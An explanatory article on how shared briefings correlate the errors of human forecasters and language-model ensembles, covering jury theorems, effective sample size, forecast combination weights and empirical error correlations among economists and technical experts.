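# Correlated errors when forecasters or model ensembles share the same briefing material

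## What it means for forecasters' errors to be correlated

Forecasters' errors are correlated when the forecasters tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Suppose ten analysts work separately to estimate how many vehicles a carmaker will deliver next quarter. They all start from the same background packet, where a typo puts last quarter's deliveries at 440,000 instead of 400,000. Deliveries then hold steady at 400,000, and all ten estimates come out too high, even though some of the analysts may have reasoned very well. Because the estimates all miss in the same direction, their average is about as wrong as a typical one.

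People who average forecasts count on one forecaster's mistake to offset another's, but mistakes with a common source do not offset each other. The packet is a briefing, which here means any material that every member of a group gets before forecasting. A set of news articles or the text of a prompt given to an AI system can also be a briefing. Briefings also improve accuracy, since an analyst with no packet might have been off by far more than 40,000. Anyone who briefs a group therefore has to judge when the gain in each forecaster's accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

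### The common part and the individual part

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define a forecasting task as a prediction about something not yet observed, made from the information available before a set moment. A briefing is the portion of that information that the whole group has in common. The forecast error is the forecast minus what happened, and it splits into a part that every member shares and a part peculiar to each. Here are five of the ten analysts, in thousands of vehicles:

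| Analyst | Estimate | Error | Common part | Individual part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 452 | +52 | +40 | +12 |
| B | 431 | +31 | +40 | −9 |
| C | 446 | +46 | +40 | +6 |
| D | 437 | +37 | +40 | −3 |
| E | 434 | +34 | +40 | −6 |
| Average | 440 | +40 | +40 | 0 |

Averaging removes the last column and leaves the one before it. (These invented numbers cancel exactly. In a real group the individual parts leave a remainder, which tends to shrink as the group grows.)

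The five estimates are also close together. A reader who assumed they were independent would calculate from their spread that the average was accurate to within about 4,000 vehicles, but it is off by ten times that. Close agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the analysts could have made errors independently.

The correlation between two forecasters' errors measures how those errors rise and fall together over many questions, on a scale from −1 to 1. A single question can show a shared error but not a correlation. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a paper on networks of AI agents, models each agent's error as a shared term plus an independent one. The correlation between two agents' errors is then the shared term's fraction of the total variance, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the shared term has a typical size of 3 and the independent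 term a typical size of 4, their variances are 9 and 16, and the correlation is 9/25, or 0.36. A later formula uses the same variances to give the precision of the group's average.

Correlation does not capture a shared error that stays constant across questions, because it measures only how errors vary around each forecaster's own average error. If every briefing packet raised every estimate by exactly 40,000, the correlation could be zero even though the group's estimates were 40,000 too high on average. It therefore helps to know the direction of the group's average error as well as the correlation. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports both for language models' live trading calls, where the shared error tended towards optimism about prices.

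A crowd can be accurate even when most of its members are not. In the classic demonstration, *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) examined 787 guesses of the dressed weight of an ox at a livestock show in Plymouth. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1% of the reported 1,198. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected these figures using Galton's own papers. The ox weighed 1,197 pounds, the median guess was 1,208, and the mean guess was exactly right.

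### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts are probabilities of an event, such as a company filing for a stock listing by March. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) defines the error of such a forecast as the probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under this definition, two forecasters' errors can match perfectly even when neither has made a mistake. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two forecasters independently estimate that chance correctly. Both have an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it does not. Some of the correlation that researchers measure between forecasters' errors comes from the unpredictability of the events, and no change to the briefing would remove it.

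The most common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared error averaged over questions, with lower scores better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that does not happen scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on that question. If the event had happened, the score would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecaster with no skill who always answers 50% scores 0.25 (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*).

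The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better and zero is perfect. The same failed 80% forecast gave 20% to the true outcome, so it scores ln 0.2, or about −1.61. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. The logarithmic rule penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily.

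Squared errors also show exactly how much averaging helps. The five analysts' squared errors average 1,661, in squared thousands, while the squared error of their average estimate is 1,600. The difference of 61 equals the variance of their estimates around their own mean, and the same identity holds for any group and for Brier scores. If the typist's mistake were corrected, lowering every estimate by 40, averaging would still reduce the squared error by 61, but that would be all of the error. The typo added a large error that averaging cannot remove.

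### How a language model produces a forecast

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write text of its own. Its knowledge stops at some date, so a forecasting system that uses one generally has to look things up. The system that Halawi and colleagues built is old by the standards of the field, but its steps are still recognisable in current ones:

1. The model receives a question, some background and the rules for settling it.
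2. It writes search queries, some about the question as a whole and some about smaller questions into which it has broken it.
3. News services return articles. A cheaper model rates their relevance, discards the weak ones and summarises the rest. (This whole step of finding documents and putting them in front of the model is retrieval.)
4. The 15 most relevant summaries go into the prompt, the text that the forecasting model reads before it answers.
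5. Two versions of the model GPT-4 give three probabilities each, and the system combines the six into one, with the extreme answers trimmed.

Several forecasts combined in this way make up an ensemble. The six forecasts here all rest on the same summaries, so if the search missed the decisive article, all six lack its information. Retrieval still improved accuracy with the standard version of GPT-4, lowering the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.186.

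Such systems now compete with expert humans. In the summer 2026 round of FutureEval, a tournament series run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points per question.

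Those points come from a logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, *FutureEval Spring Results* defines the score as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the professionals say 80% and the bots 72%, the bots lose about 10.5 points. A gap of 0.26 points on such a question would mean the professionals said 80% and the bots 79.8%.

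### Where forecasts can share an input

Ensemble members may look like separate forecasters but share a source, the most basic being the model itself. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system in which several agents, each a running copy of a language model with a search tool, research a question separately before a supervising agent looks into their disagreements. They found single runs unstable. A run might miss a key fact, use the wrong base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past), or produce an odd answer by chance. Averaging repeated forecasts reduces errors of that kind. But the models also gave probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when the true probability was around 85%. Alur and colleagues think this bias probably comes from the later stages of training. Adding more runs doesn't remove it because every run shares it, so they used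 a statistical correction that pushes the combined probability away from 50%. The correction works because the bias is similar across questions. Nobody could have fitted one in advance for the typist's error in the carmaker's packet, because that error occurred only once.

Some builders consider correlation when choosing models. The highest-ranked open-source bot in the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament combined several companies' models and included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with the other models' forecasts.

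The prompt is another shared input. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own that spring. Most did one internet search, put the resulting news summary into a prompt of about 30 lines, asked the model for five forecasts and submitted a combination of them. The bots used different models but the same prompt, which included a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That is probably sound advice, since 67% of the tournament's yes-or-no questions resolved No. But when something did change, the reminder would have nudged every answer from all 65 bots the wrong way.

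Search results work much like the analysts' packet, and how strongly they correlate forecasts depends on who does the searching. In Halawi and colleagues' system, every forecast used the same search. Alur and colleagues' agents each choose their own queries and follow up on what they find, so they can read quite different things, although they all use the same search provider. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview, winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, against 1.0 for the others. This difference is consistent with varied evidence helping, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that better builders do more research, and a comparison of averages cannot distinguish the two.

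Finally, a forecaster may see a prediction market price. People on these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. ForecastBench, a widely used test of forecasting systems, takes some of its questions from such markets and shows the price, so a system can do well by repeating it. *Not So Fast*, from the commercial forecasting firm Good Judgment, calls this the copying problem. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the argument. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. When many systems stay close to the same displayed price, their agreement adds little information beyond that price.

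### Sharing information, sharing an error, and influence

Forecasters share information when they know the same thing, which does no harm by itself. Everyone who entered the Plymouth competition could presumably look at the same ox, and the crowd did well partly for that reason. Good shared information can even improve a forecast while raising the correlation between errors. If ten forecasters have independent errors with a typical size of 30, their average will typically be off by about 9.5. If they all then receive a packet that reduces the typical size of their individual errors to 10 but adds a common error of typical size 5, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, yet the average is typically off by only about 5.9. With a hundred forecasters, the same packet makes the average worse, raising its typical error from about 3.0 to 5.1, because a crowd of that size already averages away most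 of its individual errors.

Forecasters share an error when their forecasts miss in the same direction, which can happen even if they haven't seen the same document. For example, two copies of a model that both give forecasts too close to 50% share an error even if they were given different articles.

Influence is different again, because one forecaster's answer becomes part of what another knows. One analyst influenced a colleague if the colleague's estimate would have changed had the analyst written down a different number. In the carmaker case, the other estimates would have stayed the same, and only a change to the packet would have shifted the whole group. The packet is a common cause, meaning that it acts on several forecasters at once and so links their errors.

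*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source. By the test above, that source is a common cause rather than a form of social influence, because people can consult it without learning what the others think.

The distinction affects what a tournament or an employer can do about the problem. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus let its professionals see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, but hid those forecasts from the bots. Hiding forecasts prevents forecasters from influencing one another, but it doesn't prevent errors that come from a prompt or news summary they have all read. The ten analysts already worked alone, and having someone check the delivery figure would have helped them.

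## Shared evidence and the limits of majority judgment

Many panels have to choose between two answers rather than estimate a number, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a company will file for a stock listing by March. If such a panel decides by majority vote and all its members rely on the same briefing, the briefing limits how often the panel can be right, and adding members cannot raise that limit. The argument for this limit began as a correction to a much older theorem, under which a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

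### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the older theorem in 1785. A group votes on two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct, and the majority wins. The usual modern version has two premises:

- Competence: whichever alternative is correct, each voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and p is more than 1/2.
- Independence: the votes are independent of one another given the state of the world, meaning given which alternative is in fact correct.

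It follows that larger groups are right more often than smaller ones (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. Because the votes are independent, the fraction of correct votes in a large group is very likely to be close to p, which is more than half.

The condition "given the state of the world" is needed because the votes of competent people cannot be independent outright. A "guilty" vote from one competent juror makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and therefore that the next juror will vote "guilty". Conditional independence requires only that this connection disappear once the truth is held fixed. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, illustrate the idea with flu, which can cause both a sore throat and a fever. Among people in general,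 a sore throat makes a fever more likely because it makes flu more likely. Among people who certainly have flu, those with a sore throat are no more likely than the rest to have a fever, because the common cause, flu, accounts for the whole connection between the two symptoms.

Condorcet's independence premise depends on a causal assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) show in *Independent Opinions?* that votes are independent in his sense if no vote influences another and the truth is the only thing that influences more than one of them. A secret ballot secures the first condition but not the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several other common causes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and heat or noise in the room.

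### One body of evidence

Dietrich and List put the evidence between the truth and the votes. They make three assumptions.

Whether the defendant committed the crime affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence they share, which includes everything they see and hear, from testimony to the defendant's manner in court. Once that evidence is fixed, the truth makes no further difference to how anyone votes.

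The jurors' votes are independent given the evidence they share. Jurors disagree only because they interpret that evidence differently. One juror may take the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, and another as a sign of guilt.

Whatever the evidence, each juror is more likely than not to read it correctly, which means reaching the same conclusion as an ideal observer. This observer draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence but doesn't know the truth. A juror's chance of matching that conclusion might be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing.

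Evidence is misleading when even its best interpretation points to the wrong answer. For example, if the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene and that person has no alibi, an ideal observer might well convict them.

Under these assumptions, Condorcet's reasoning shows that as the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. The majority is then wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way. Dietrich and List offer a test of whether a real jury fits these assumptions. If you knew the defendant was guilty and watched the first ten jurors vote to acquit, you would suspect that something in the evidence was badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. Under Condorcet's premise, the first ten votes wouldn't change how likely the eleventh juror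 is to acquit.

Dietrich and List note that their results hold both when the truth causes the evidence, as when a crime leaves traces, and when the evidence comes before the event, as it does for a forecaster. A defendant's purchase of a gun two days before a shooting, for example, is evidence of guilt, though the shooting did not cause it. The argument requires that the truth and the votes be connected only through the evidence.

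### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence points the right way with probability 0.85 and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.7. A juror can be right by reading sound evidence correctly, with probability 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, or by misreading misleading evidence, with probability 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. Each juror is therefore right 64% of the time.

For a whole jury, 0.7 is replaced by M, the probability that most members read the evidence correctly, so the jury's accuracy is 0.85 × M + 0.15 × (1 − M). With eleven jurors, M is about 0.922 and the jury's accuracy is about 79.5%. The table compares these juries with juries whose members are also right 64% of the time but vote independently given the truth, as Condorcet's theorem requires.

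| Jurors | Same evidence | Independent given the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| 11 | 79.5% | 83.4% |
| 21 | 83.2% | 90.7% |
| 101 | 85.0% | 99.8% |
| Unlimited | 85% | 100% |

Sharing the evidence reduces the accuracy of a jury of three by less than one percentage point. The reduction is about four points for eleven jurors and fifteen for 101. Anyone who tested the theory on very small panels could easily conclude that the dependence was harmless.

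These figures average over cases with sound evidence and cases with misleading evidence. Enlarging the jury makes it more accurate when the evidence is sound and less accurate when it is misleading. A single juror given misleading evidence is still right 30% of the time, by misreading it. A jury of eleven is right only about 8% of the time, and a very large jury almost never, because the jurors who misread the evidence are usually in the minority.

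Shared evidence also makes agreement among jurors less informative than it appears. Suppose guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, and all eleven jurors vote to convict. If the jurors were independent, the probability of guilt would be 99.8%. With shared evidence it is 85.0%, compared with 84.0% after a vote of eight to three. Dietrich and List conclude that if a conviction requires a probability of guilt above 95%, no vote based on evidence of this quality can justify one, even a unanimous vote by a jury of ten million.

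Earlier studies of dependent votes had found no such ceiling. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free speech, and Correlated Votes* (Ladha 1992) considered votes that are correlated because a few schools of thought dominate. According to Dietrich and List, a large group in models of that kind still approaches certainty, though more slowly, as long as the correlations are not too high. Much the same is true when voters copy an opinion leader. A condition reported in Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* implies that voters who would be right 70% of the time by themselves can each copy the leader up to about 29% of the time before the group stops approaching certainty as it grows.

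A jury's accuracy has a ceiling when there are cases in which most members go wrong together, and two juries with the same pairwise correlation between votes can have very different numbers of such cases. In the worked example, jurors are right 64% of the time and the correlation between two jurors' being right is only about 0.09. A second jury could match both figures with evidence that is often unclear but never misleading, if each juror read it correctly with probability 0.55 in 72% of cases and 0.87 in the other 28%. Yet a large enough jury of this second kind would almost always be right.

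### How well the premises hold

Real jurors know things that are not in evidence. Courts tell them to ignore such knowledge, and Dietrich and List appeal partly to that rule, but no one tells a panel of forecasters to forget what they know about an industry. Private knowledge lets the truth influence votes independently of the shared evidence, and enough of it removes the ceiling on the majority's accuracy. The model still applies if some jurors miss part of the evidence, since whatever they do use still comes from it.

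A little private knowledge does not raise the limit on the group's accuracy, at least under majority voting. Suppose it raises each juror's chance of being right when the evidence misleads from 30% to 45%, and changes nothing when the evidence is sound. Each juror's overall accuracy rises to about 66%. But in a large group, most jurors still vote the wrong way whenever the evidence is misleading, so the limit stays at 85%. The limit rises only if private knowledge leads more than half of the jurors to the right answer in at least some of the misleading cases.

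The case for an infallible crowd is strongest when each new member brings new evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, several doctors might each run a separate test on a patient for a virus. Each additional doctor would then add information, whereas an additional juror adds only another interpretation of the same evidence. Even so, something in the patient's physiology could spoil every test at once, so the doctors' errors would still have a common cause.

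Members of a group may also misread evidence in the same way. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2011), in *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, give the example of economists advising in 2007, before the banking crisis, who shared theoretical assumptions as well as evidence, such as bank balance sheets that appeared safe. The majority in such a group converges on the interpretation that the members' shared assumptions lead to, which need not be the ideal one. Suppose that in one case in ten, whether or not the evidence is sound, some feature of it leads most members to the same misinterpretation. The limit in the worked example would then fall from 85% to 78%. It would not fall further because a majority that misreads misleading evidence reaches the correct answer. Language models can also share habits of misreading before they are given any briefing.

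A shared misreading violates the assumption that jurors are more likely than not to interpret any given body of evidence correctly. It can be hard to tell from outside whether the evidence was misleading or nearly everyone misinterpreted it. Dietrich and Spiekermann's later theorems don't require this distinction. In these theorems, a problem is hard if voters are more likely to be wrong than right about it, and easy if the reverse is true.

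### Conditioning on all the common causes

Dietrich and Spiekermann define the problem a group faces as the truth together with everything that influences more than one vote, including shared evidence, shared theories and the temperature of the room. If all of this is fixed and the voters don't influence one another, it is generally safe to treat their votes as independent.

Holding the whole problem fixed, including the evidence, makes independence plausible but undermines the competence premise, because voters will sometimes face a problem on which they are probably wrong. A juror who is right in most trials may be wrong in nearly all trials of some narrow type, such as those in which an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security camera footage. Holding only the truth fixed averages over helpful and misleading evidence, so competence is plausible but independence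 is not. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the premises of the classical theorem are almost never justified together, and that this is the source of its conclusion that large crowds are infallible.

Their simplest replacement assumes that voters are right with probability p on every easy problem and 1 − p on every hard one, with p above one half. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, rising towards that limit if most problems are easy and falling towards it if most are hard. The worked example is an instance of this theorem, with p = 0.7 and 85% of problems easy.

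The symmetry between p and 1 − p is necessary. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of the problems are easy and half are difficult, and each economist is right on 99% of the easy ones and 49% of the difficult ones. A single economist is therefore right on 74% of problems overall. A huge panel would be right on every easy problem and wrong on every difficult one, so its overall accuracy would be 50%, no better than a coin toss. Accuracy falls very slowly as the panel grows, though. On the same assumptions, a panel of 101 would still be right about 71% of the time, and it would take something like 10,000 voters to get close to 50%. This is more of a worry for the theory of elections than for forecasting panels.

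To exclude such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann's more general theorem requires a "tendency to competence": a voter's chance of being right must be some distance above one half at least as often as it is the same distance below. For example, it must be 0.7 at least as often as 0.3. The economists violate this condition because their chance is 0.49 half of the time and never 0.51. Where the condition holds and votes are independent given the problem, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the problem is easy, plus half the probability that it is exactly balanced. This limit is less than 1 unless voters are competent on every problem they could face. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore keep the claim that larger groups are more reliable, but consider the claim that huge groups are infallible to be false in almost all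 real applications.

Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the assumption that easy problems outnumber hard ones. If the opposite were true, they argue, voters who noticed that they were usually wrong could reverse all their answers and usually be right. This is a good argument about recurring errors, such as the bias towards 50% that Alur and colleagues corrected in their language models. But it doesn't help a panel with a particular case, because members misled by the evidence can't tell that they should reverse their answer in that case.

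### What the vote of a briefed panel can show

Adding members to a panel that shares a briefing gives a better indication of what the briefing suggests, but no indication of whether the briefing is right. If 101 analysts read the same packet and 70 of them expect the company to file by March, the organiser can be confident that a careful reader of the packet would expect it too, but could have learned nearly as much from the first 21 analysts.

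Dietrich and List, however, allow some bodies of evidence to be harder to interpret than others. If the harder ones are also more often misleading, a narrow majority in a large panel is a reason to distrust the briefing. Private knowledge can have a similar effect, since members who know better will dissent when the packet is wrong. Neither helps when a misleading packet is as clear as a sound one and nobody knows better. The typist's error in the carmaker's packet was such a case, because 440,000 is as easy to read as 400,000.

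Improving the briefing can therefore raise accuracy more than enlarging the panel. In the worked example, raising the probability that the evidence points the right way from 0.85 to 0.90 increases the chance that the majority of an eleven-member panel is right from 79.5% to 83.7%. Adding ten members instead increases it only to 83.2%. The better briefing also raises the limit on accuracy for any panel that uses it later.

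Even the best briefing leaves some limit on the majority's accuracy, because the events are uncertain. A panel that votes yes whenever its packet correctly supports an 85% chance will be wrong about 15% of the time. In Dietrich and List's terms, the evidence is misleading in those cases.

Withholding the briefing removes this ceiling but can make each member less accurate. Suppose that without it each member would be right only 58% of the time, with votes independent given the truth. A majority of eleven such members would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 79.5% for eleven briefed members. With 101 members, the figures would be about 95% without the briefing and 85% with it. The larger panel does better without the briefing only if its members' votes are independent, and people without a shared briefing may still read the same newspapers.

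## How many independent forecasters a correlated group is worth

When forecasters' errors are correlated, the group's average is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent forecasters, called the effective number of forecasters. If errors correlate at 0.3, ten forecasters are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 3.3.

### The variance of an average

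Suppose n forecasters make errors that average zero over many questions. Each forecaster's errors have variance s², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The error of the group's average forecast is the sum of the n errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n².

The variance of a sum includes each forecaster's variance, s², and the covariance between each forecaster and every other, which is rs². There are n terms of the first kind and n(n − 1) of the second, so

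variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero while r stays the same. The agents from earlier have a shared error with a typical size of 3 and independent errors with a typical size of 4, so s² is 25 and r is 0.36. Averaging ten of them cuts the independent variance from 16 to 1.6 but leaves the shared variance at 9, for a total of 10.6.

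Suppose n forecasters each have error variance s², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The average of their forecasts has error variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent forecasters of the same accuracy has error variance s²/m. The two variances are equal when m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is the effective number of independent forecasters in the group. For positive r, this number never exceeds 1/r.

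| Forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) asked how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker with the same uncertainty as a group of dependent ones. They concentrated on errors that follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables). They called the upper bounds "remarkably low" and found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. Survey statisticians already had the same formula, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on the design effect,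 a measure of how much precision a survey loses when its respondents resemble one another. A similar limit applies when experts give probabilities. In the model from *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), a large group of experts who all have the same correlation r with one another approaches 1/r times the informativeness of a single expert.

The effective number compares a group with independent forecasters who are just as accurate, so it is a poor guide to whether a briefing helps. The packet that cut forecasters' individual errors from a typical size of 30 to 10, but added a common error of 5, reduces the effective number of a ten-member group from 10 to 3.6. Yet it makes that group's average more accurate. The packet stops improving the average at 32 members, where the variance is about 28 with or without it. If the unbriefed errors are independent,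 the break-even size is the reduction in individual variance divided by the common variance the briefing adds, here (900 − 100)/25.

### Why the best weight can be negative

If all forecasters are equally accurate and equally correlated, no weighted average has a smaller error variance than the simple average, though the simple average can still give too much weight to information they all share. If their accuracy differs, the best weight for a forecaster can be zero or negative.

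Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why, starting from a formula that Bates and Granger published in 1969. If the better of two forecasters has errors of typical size a and the worse has errors of typical size b, the combination with the smallest variance gives the worse forecaster a weight of

(a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

and the better forecaster the rest. The weight is negative whenever r is greater than a/b.

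Suppose two analysts estimate the carmaker's deliveries with typical errors of 20,000 and 40,000, and their errors correlate at 0.8. The best combination gives the better analyst a weight of 4/3 and the worse one −1/3. If the better analyst estimates 440,000 and the worse one 470,000, the combined estimate is 430,000, which is below both. The two analysts tend to miss in the same direction, and the worse one tends to miss by more, so the worse analyst's higher estimate suggests that both are too high. The combination has a typical error of about 17,900, compared with 20,000 for the better analyst alone and 28,600 for a simple average.

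Few people who combine forecasts should weight them this way, because they have to estimate the weights from past errors. Suppose two analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the first analyst's typical error is 20,000. The second analyst gets half the weight if their typical error is also 20,000, but −14% if it is 23,000. A short track record can produce that difference in typical error by chance.

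Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989), a review of more than 200 works, reported that it is usually better to ignore correlations when setting weights. An important reason, according to Winkler and Clemen's *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, is that estimated weights are unstable. The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero, which makes the weights more stable. Radchenko and colleagues found that zero is rarely the best cut-off in simulations, and that allowing some negative weights can help. With a tuned cut-off, their combinations of forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey beat the simple average by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

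### What disagreement shows

The identity that gave the benefit of averaging the five analysts' estimates is known as the ambiguity decomposition. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, and "ambiguity" was their word for the members' disagreement, meaning the variance of their estimates around their own mean. Written out, it is

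group's squared error = average member's squared error − disagreement

Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to an event and another gives 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Both forecasts are 0.15 from their mean of 75%, so the disagreement is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. Subtracting this from 0.085 gives 0.0625, which is the squared error of a 75% forecast.

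In this identity, more disagreement improves the group as long as it doesn't increase the members' own errors, as Krogh and Vedelsby note. If the forecaster who said 60% had said 40%, the disagreement would have risen to 0.0625, but the average member's squared error would have risen by more, to 0.185. The group's squared error would have nearly doubled, to 0.1225.

Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, show why the two terms are hard to separate. When members' errors vary more, both the average squared error and the disagreement tend to rise. If all members have the same average error, or bias, the expected disagreement is (1 − 1/n)(1 − r)s². Two groups can therefore disagree equally little for opposite reasons, one because its members are accurate (small s²) and the other because they share their errors (large r). Brown and colleagues also give a version of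 the variance formula that allows for bias. With equal variances and correlations it becomes

expected squared error of the group = bias² + s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The bias term doesn't depend on n or r, so neither a larger group nor a less correlated one reduces it.

Disagreement is useful because anyone can calculate it before the outcome is known. The average member's squared error must be at least as large as the disagreement, because a squared error can't be negative. Wide disagreement therefore guarantees that some members have large errors.

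Krogh and Vedelsby also tried creating disagreement by withholding evidence. They trained five networks to approximate a simple function from 200 examples, and held back a different 40 from each network. The group's error was about the same as when every network saw all 200. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it, and they couldn't say when it would help.

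Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined about 50 years of nominal GDP forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. In quarters when the economists' forecasts were more spread out, their average tended to be further from the truth. This is consistent with the identity. Some quarters are probably harder to forecast, which increases both the members' errors and their disagreement.

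### Correlations measured among economists

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used the same survey to measure how much averaging helps. Their data run from 1968 to 2023, and the survey has had about 40 participants since 1990. For each group size from one to twenty, they repeatedly drew economists at random, averaged their forecasts of growth and inflation, and recorded the mean squared error. They then found the correlation between economists' errors that best fitted the results.

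| | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, across four forecast horizons | 0.80–0.84 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Squared error of 5 economists' average, relative to one economist (shortest horizon) | 84% | 66% |
| Squared error of 15 economists' average, relative to one economist (shortest horizon) | 82% | 61% |
| Effective number for 40 economists (shortest horizon) | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The last row shows the effective number, calculated by applying the formula to their estimates. For growth, 40 economists are worth little more than one independent forecaster. Diebold and colleagues suggest that averaging improves inflation forecasts more than growth forecasts because economists disagree more about how to model inflation, whereas simple models of short-term growth are hard to beat.

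*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) reports similar results for the survey. A randomly chosen participant is off by 22% on average, and the combined forecast is off by about 20%. If the correlation between participants' errors were 0.8, averaging a large group would reduce the typical error by about a tenth, which is roughly the improvement seen here.

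Diebold and colleagues conclude that averaging more than five to ten forecasters adds little. Under the variance formula, a group of n achieves a fraction 1 − 1/n of the reduction in squared error that an unlimited group would achieve, whatever the correlation. Five forecasters therefore achieve 80% of it and ten achieve 90%, so this group size does not indicate how correlated the economists are. The correlation determines the size of the full reduction, which for growth is only about a fifth of one economist's squared error.

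The formula assumes that forecasters are all equally accurate and equally correlated with one another. Diebold and colleagues tested this assumption on real economists and rejected it, but they also proved that the formula holds exactly for the average over all possible groups of a given size, if s² is the average variance and r is the average covariance divided by s². A particular group of five can still be much better or worse than average, which they give as a reason not to conclude that surveys have too many members.

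These correlations don't show that economists copy one another or rely too heavily on the same data. An unforeseen shock gives all of them a similar error, and the sample includes the pandemic. Diebold and colleagues also fitted their correlation to squared errors without first subtracting each economist's average error, so any constant bias the economists shared would raise the correlation.

### Correlations measured among technical experts

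Researchers at Delft University of Technology have collected a different kind of evidence from panels that assess technical risks. Besides the quantities of interest, the experts estimate some quantities whose true values the researchers know or later learn. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) analysed 28 panels. They recorded only whether each expert's central estimate was above or below the true value, and correlated those results between experts.

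Eight experts estimated 23 quantities for a nuclear safety study of dispersion, and the average correlation between experts was 0.55. All eight guessed too low on eight of the quantities and too high on two. If their errors had been independent, with each expert having the same overall tendency to guess low, all eight would have been expected to guess too low on fewer than one quantity. The average correlation was lower, at 0.32, among five investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents.

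Correlations between the directions of errors can't be compared directly with the economists' figures. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the truth, a correlation of 0.55 between directions corresponds to about 0.76 between the errors themselves, and 0.32 corresponds to about 0.48.

Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels, and they remark that many people would have expected more dependence. But 11 of the 12 panels with at least 15 test quantities and a reported test result showed significant dependence, compared with only 1 of the 14 panels with fewer than 15. The most likely explanation is that the panels with fewer test quantities provided too little data to reveal a correlation.

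Kallen and Cooke tried combining the estimates with a method that accounts for their average correlation, but in both panels they report in detail, the combined forecast was less well calibrated than one that weighted the estimates equally.

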